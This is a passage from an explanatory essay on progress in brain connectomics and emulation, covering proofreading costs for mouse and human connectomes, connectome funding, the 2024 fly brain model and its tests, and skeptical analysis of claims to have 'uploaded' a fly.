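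He also gives a speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, but doesn't specify whether the hours are human work or computer time. Human work fits the other evidence better. At that speed, a cubic millimetre takes about 15,000 hours, or 7 person-years. Eighty times that is about 600 person-years, which is within the range that the MICrONS edits imply for proofreading without PATHFINDER. If the hours were computer time, they would hardly matter, because 850 computers could process a mouse brain in a year.

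| Method | Person-years per mm³ | Person-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing by hand (Seung's two figures from 2012) | 100,000 to 1 million | 100 billion to 1 trillion |
| Correcting software at the MICrONS pace | 500 to 5,000 | 500 million to 5 billion |
| Correcting software, 2023 estimate for the mouse | 200 | 200 million |
| PATHFINDER, if its hours are human | 7 | 7 million |

In the reconstruction of Seung's 40-year forecast, the labour of tracing halves every two years from 2012, which would cut it about 90-fold by 2025, to between 1 and 11 billion person-years for a human brain. The MICrONS pace roughly matches this or is somewhat ahead. The schedule would not reach PATHFINDER's 7 million person-years until about 2039 to 2046. Some of the gain predates the forecast, since the software of 2012 was already faster than tracing by hand, and PATHFINDER may be slower on axons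 that cross an entire brain. Even so, the evidence so far supports Seung's most doubtful assumption, that tracing would improve at least as fast as computers.

At 7 person-years per cubic millimetre, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. At the wages implied by Wellcome's figures ($70,000 to $210,000 a year), that would cost $260 to $780 million instead of $7 to $21 billion. Computing might then be the largest single cost. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) adapts Wellcome's estimate to put alignment and segmentation at $800 million. He adds that just storing the raw images in the cloud would cost over a billion dollars, so software may have to process them as they arrive and discard most of them.

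Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which serves as a barcode. They then swell the tissue with a polymer, a technique called expansion microscopy, until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the fine branches. Dyes show which tags each branch contains. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible barcodes. Software can match two distant fragments by their barcodes even if the images between them are unclear, and can avoid merging neighbours whose barcodes differ.

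Even if the barcodes were spread evenly, about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one. This matters little when those neurons are far apart, but long axons bring distant neurons together, so E11 Bio wants millions or billions of combinations. In December 2024 Payne predicted a 100-fold cut in cost and a whole mouse connectome within five years, based on a plan to increase both the number of barcodes and the imaged volume about tenfold every year. His evidence at the time was a pilot study in part of the hippocampus. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest that a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million. Schons, who has no stake in barcoding, gives two estimates, $100 million and the low hundreds of millions. His higher estimate seems the safest of these figures because nobody has yet run the new methods together on a whole brain.

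### Who would map the mouse

The closest programme to Seung's grand challenge is one that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Seung estimated in 2012 that the project would take a decade, but always on the condition that somebody took it on, and the estimate was still about a decade when the work began.

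That condition has since become less likely to hold. The money comes from the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, and Zimmer reported that Congress cut the initiative's funding by 40% in 2024 and that a bill signed in March 2025 cut it by another 20%. If the second cut applied to what remained after the first, the initiative was left with less than half its earlier budget. Davi Bock, a neuroscientist at the University of Vermont whose group imaged the female fly brain, called the mouse "totally doable" but said that long projects need predictable funding. Private and philanthropic money could fill the gap, and the cuts will matter less if newer methods turn out to be cheaper.

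Twenty-seven forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 58% chance that somebody will release an exabyte-scale connectome, about one mouse brain, by June 2031 (*Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped*, 2021). They were more optimistic than either Wellcome or the NIH, but 27 people is a small sample.

Seung Lab has shut down its image analysis and now studies what the finished maps reveal about brain function. It says it is "passing the baton" to Zetta AI, a company that aligns images, traces neurons and proofreads the results for other research groups. According to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*, Thomas Macrina, a former doctoral student of Seung's, launched and runs the company, and several other members of the laboratory have joined him. The laboratory still takes part in the NIH project.

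Seung has become vaguer about dates as the maps have improved. The 2020 commentary gives no year for the mouse, and neither does his laboratory's website. When he spoke to Princeton University about MICrONS in 2025, he asked whether anyone could ever simulate a human brain, but gave no date. His most precise public forecast for the human map is still the 40-year estimate from 2012.

### The human brain

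Researchers who make connectomes do not expect a human one soon. Viren Jain, who leads Google's team, told Marini in 2024 that mapping a human brain with existing methods might take "billions of dollars and hundreds of years". Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute, who worked on MICrONS, told Zimmer in 2025, "We are not going there anytime soon." Both were talking about current technology, so neither contradicts Seung's forecast that human connectomes will be possible before 2100.

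Microscopes may now be a bigger obstacle than Seung allowed for. When he forecast 40 years, he assumed that computing was the limit. But if software keeps reducing the labour, imaging will make up a growing share of the remaining work. A human brain has about 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain, so even at the speed Wellcome assumed, imaging a human brain in ten years would take 20,000 electron microscopes and cost $400 to $600 billion. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* estimates that a facility with only hundreds of electron microscopes would probably cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

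At the same wages as for the mouse, PATHFINDER's 7 million person-years of proofreading would cost between $0.5 trillion and $1.6 trillion. These sums might be nearly twice too high, because they are scaled up from the mouse by brain volume rather than by number of neurons. *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography* gives the human brain 86 billion neurons and the mouse brain 75 million, a ratio of about 1,150, which is smaller than the ratio of their volumes.

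Schons is more hopeful. He estimates that a first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars and later ones tens of billions, assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic and light microscopes replace electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy could work on a donated human brain. Barcoding is harder to use in humans because living neurons have to make the tags, so a donor would have to agree to genetic modification of the brain before death. A human project would probably have to rely on software like PATHFINDER instead.

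## 2024 to 2026: from brain maps to running models

Seung now has a company, Memazing, that is trying to build working models of brains. Vance (2025) announced it on 17 December in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. According to Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), a podcast interview with Seung released the same day, Memazing aims to use maps of animal brains to work out how they operate, and to build digital brains in software from what it learns. The podcast's introduction suggests that this could lead to AI systems that use less energy and could help align AI with human intelligence. It also calls the work a possible major step towards emulating a human brain and "perhaps, one day" uploading minds. The introduction's opening words, "It's brain uploading time", are the host's, not Seung's. The introduction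 gives no dates and no order of species, and little news of the company has followed.

In 2012 Seung said he did not know whether simulating a brain would be possible. Founding Memazing is a clear change of emphasis, but he may not think the problem has become easier. One of his complaints about the Blue Brain simulation, its random wiring, no longer applies to models of the fly, which use the fly's actual wiring. In *Connectomics 2.0*, a 2025 article in The Transmitter, he called the first of these models the start of "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation". He described a modest benefit, that simulations would save experimenters from spending months or years on dead ends.

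### How the fly model works

The best-known of these models covers the whole brain of the female fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome into a network of about 127,400 "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, one of the simplest kinds of model neuron. In the terms of the 2008 roadmap, this is roughly level 4. Each neuron i has a voltage vᵢ and a running total of recent input gᵢ, which follow three rules:

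- dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T
- dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ
- When neuron j fires, gᵢ changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse from j to i, upwards if j is excitatory and downwards if j is inhibitory.

Under the first rule, the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts over a time T of 20 milliseconds, unless input pushes it away. Under the second, the input fades within about 5 milliseconds (τ). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on its neurotransmitter, which software predicts.

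The synapse counts come from the connectome, and nearly everything else comes from earlier studies of flies. Shiu and colleagues had only one number to adjust, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and every neuron in the model has the same properties. According to the model's equations, a single volley of input through n excitatory synapses raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.043n millivolts, so about 160 synapses have to be active almost simultaneously to make it fire. Every neuron's resting firing rate is zero, so the model is silent until someone activates some of its neurons.

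### Tests in living flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the base of the proboscis, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. The result therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size and range of connection strengths.

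They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies, where they used light to make genetically modified neurons fire:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have been right 87% of the time. A more impressive result is that 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would move the proboscis did so. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct. Excluding this experiment, the figure was 84%, which is a fairer summary.

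Some of those checks only reproduced known results, but others tested new predictions. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to food. The model predicted instead that these neurons would discourage feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments in flies confirmed both parts. In a separate circuit that controls grooming of the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, which the synapse counts alone would not have shown, and recordings confirmed it.

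The model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom, which makes real flies extend the proboscis, possibly by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. All the model's neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one has no effect. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which Shiu and colleagues suspected uses neuropeptides, a class of neuromodulator. When they blocked a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This is a small example of Marder's objection about neuromodulators.

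The model contains no neuromodulators, electrical synapses or internal states such as hunger. It leaves out the shapes of neurons and the differences between their receptors, and it uses synapse counts in place of measured strengths. Its connections never change, so it cannot learn. Shiu and colleagues did not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they tested it on two fairly simple reactions, feeding and grooming. The results show that wiring contains a lot of information about function, but the model is far from a working copy of a fly.

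### Seung's predictions from wiring

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung tried to infer what neurons do from their wiring, without running a simulation. At the time, physiologists had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of the 200 or more cell types in the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. Seung chose several types that nobody understood and predicted what they would respond to.

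Three of them belong to a group called Dm3. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells, and there is one Tm1 cell for each "pixel" of the fly's compound eye. Seung plotted which Tm1 cells connect to a given Dm3 cell to estimate which part of the visual scene would activate it. The plots were narrow strips, typically about four times as long as wide, and each of the three types had its own orientation. He concluded that Dm3 cells respond to edges or bars at particular angles. He made similar predictions for three types of TmY cell, which pass signals on towards the central brain. He also found that each Dm3 type mainly inhibits cells tuned to other angles, an arrangement that theorists had proposed for the mammalian visual cortex more than 50 years earlier.

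This is a stricter test of connectomics than most earlier work, which used wiring to explain functions that physiologists had already discovered. Seung also wrote, a year before Memazing, that a network model might not improve his predictions yet because too many of its parameters were unknown, and he called synapse counts "only crude estimates" of connection strength. Any company that simulates brains from their connectomes will have to find those parameters or show that it can do without them.

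Recordings from living flies give mixed support to this approach. Srinivas Turaga's team at the Janelia Research Campus built 50 models with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathway and trained them to process simple films. The Transmitter reports that the models' activity agreed almost entirely with data from 26 earlier studies. But when Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University recorded from cells in a nearby region, they found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin thinks a connectome-based model can give a "sketch" of what a region does but is unreliable for individual cell types, which are the subject of Seung's predictions.

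### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for food, shown alongside its simulated brain activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. Eon connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing fly body simulation. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's staff selected these neurons by hand. The program translates their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom", and existing controllers for walking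 and grooming carry it out. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

The controllers produce most of the behavior in the video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them. Preserving Hope argues that a simple script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon conceded in a blog post that its staff had chosen some of the links between brain and body fairly arbitrarily. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

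The release of the male fly's connectome in September 2026 led to many similar projects, because it includes the nerve cord and anyone can download it. Programmers connected versions of it to video games such as *Doom*, *Beat Saber* and *Minecraft*. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how the *Minecraft* version left out every connection with fewer than five synapses and compressed the remaining 6.3 million into a file of about 23 megabytes. It uses the same kind of simple neuron as the 2024 model and has most of the same gaps.

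Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked into the code behind these projects in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said it had trained too heavily on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the strengths of the connectome's own connections until it did the task. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He still welcomes the projects as a way for the public to take part in science, and he thinks the nerve cord could make a large difference to serious simulations.

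### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed how misleading such demonstrations can be. They connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body and called the result a "digital sphinx". Random connections carried signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons. The activity of the worm's motor neurons went to an artificial neural network, which the team trained by trial and error to move the fly's legs as a real fly does.

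The sphinx walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and fewer neurons in total than a fly has leg motor neurons. All the learning took place in the artificial network, so the worm's connectome only had to supply signals varied enough for that network to use. A random set of connections could have done the same. Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network might also have produced Eon's walking fly, but that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell.

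This bears on Seung's 2012 test, in which friends and family judge an upload by its behaviour and might accept an impostor, as happened with the false Martin Guerre. The sphinx is a more extreme case, since its internal workings have nothing to do with the animal it imitates. But it performed only one behaviour, the one its makers had trained it to perform. Behaviour is better evidence when the model wasn't trained to produce it and the situation is new.

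*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a human example. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not. Friends and family might well notice the invented memory, so Seung's test is stronger for people than it would be for flies.

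For flies, researchers have better tests than watching behaviour. They can shuffle the model's wiring and see whether the behaviour disappears, or silence the same neuron in the model and in the animal and compare the effects. The 2024 fly model did well on both kinds of test, but only for a few circuits. In their report, Zanichelli, Shiu and three co-authors also want tests that combine behaviour with responses to controlled interference, and note that the field has no standard criteria. They keep the 2008 roadmap's rule that an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. Eon's fly falls well short of that rule.

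### What is missing besides the map

Researchers need recordings of living brains to set a model's parameters and then check its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues find that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. Most such recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active. It typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, too few to separate individual spikes, and recordings last minutes or hours. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

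Recording of neural activity has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, by a measure that combines the number of neurons with the speed of the recording. But researchers have to keep the animal alive while they record and reach cells deep inside its head, whereas they can spend years imaging a dead brain preserved in resin. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future, even as connectomes of those brains become feasible. They also point out that very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal, and that passively watching neurons is often not enough to determine a model's parameters, so researchers have to activate or silence neurons and measure the effect on others.

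Chemical signals are even harder, because brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals and sensors exist for only a small fraction of them. Nobody knows how many of these an emulation would need to include.

The authors propose to get around these gaps by collecting everything (wiring, activity, molecules and the effects of interference) in worms, zebrafish and flies, learning the rules that connect structure to function, and applying those rules to mammals. Seung's 2024 paper is an early attempt at such rules. The plan would fail if the rules did not carry over from flies to mammals. Mineault notes that they might not, because wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely fixes what a fly's circuits do, while learning has a much bigger role in the mammalian cortex.

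Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the roadmap predicted, at least for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with such neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can manage. It would also take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of four to eight of those processors. The main hardware problems are now memory and the speed of communication between chips.

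### When a human brain might run on a computer

Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, has the shortest timeline. In March 2026 he said the migration of minds to the cloud was 5 to 10 years away, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). That would be 2031 to 2036. Eon was raising money at the time, so he had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

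The Decoder reports that Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The US government's programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Unless Eon can map the rest far faster, it will have to guess most of the wiring, which is what Seung criticised Blue Brain for doing. The timeline for human emulation has the same problem on a larger scale, and Sandberg's 2014 model put the chance of achieving it before 2040 at 2.4%.

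Schons, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, thinks that people reading his essay could plausibly live to see the first human brain running on a computer. He expects this in the next few decades rather than the next few years. His more specific estimate, the late 2040s, depends on someone first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. A fly would qualify, and its wiring is already available, so progress towards emulating one is the best early check on his forecast. But Preserving Hope reports that, before Eon's video, many fly neuroscientists thought even a fly upload was probably decades away. If they are right, the late 2040s is too early for a human.
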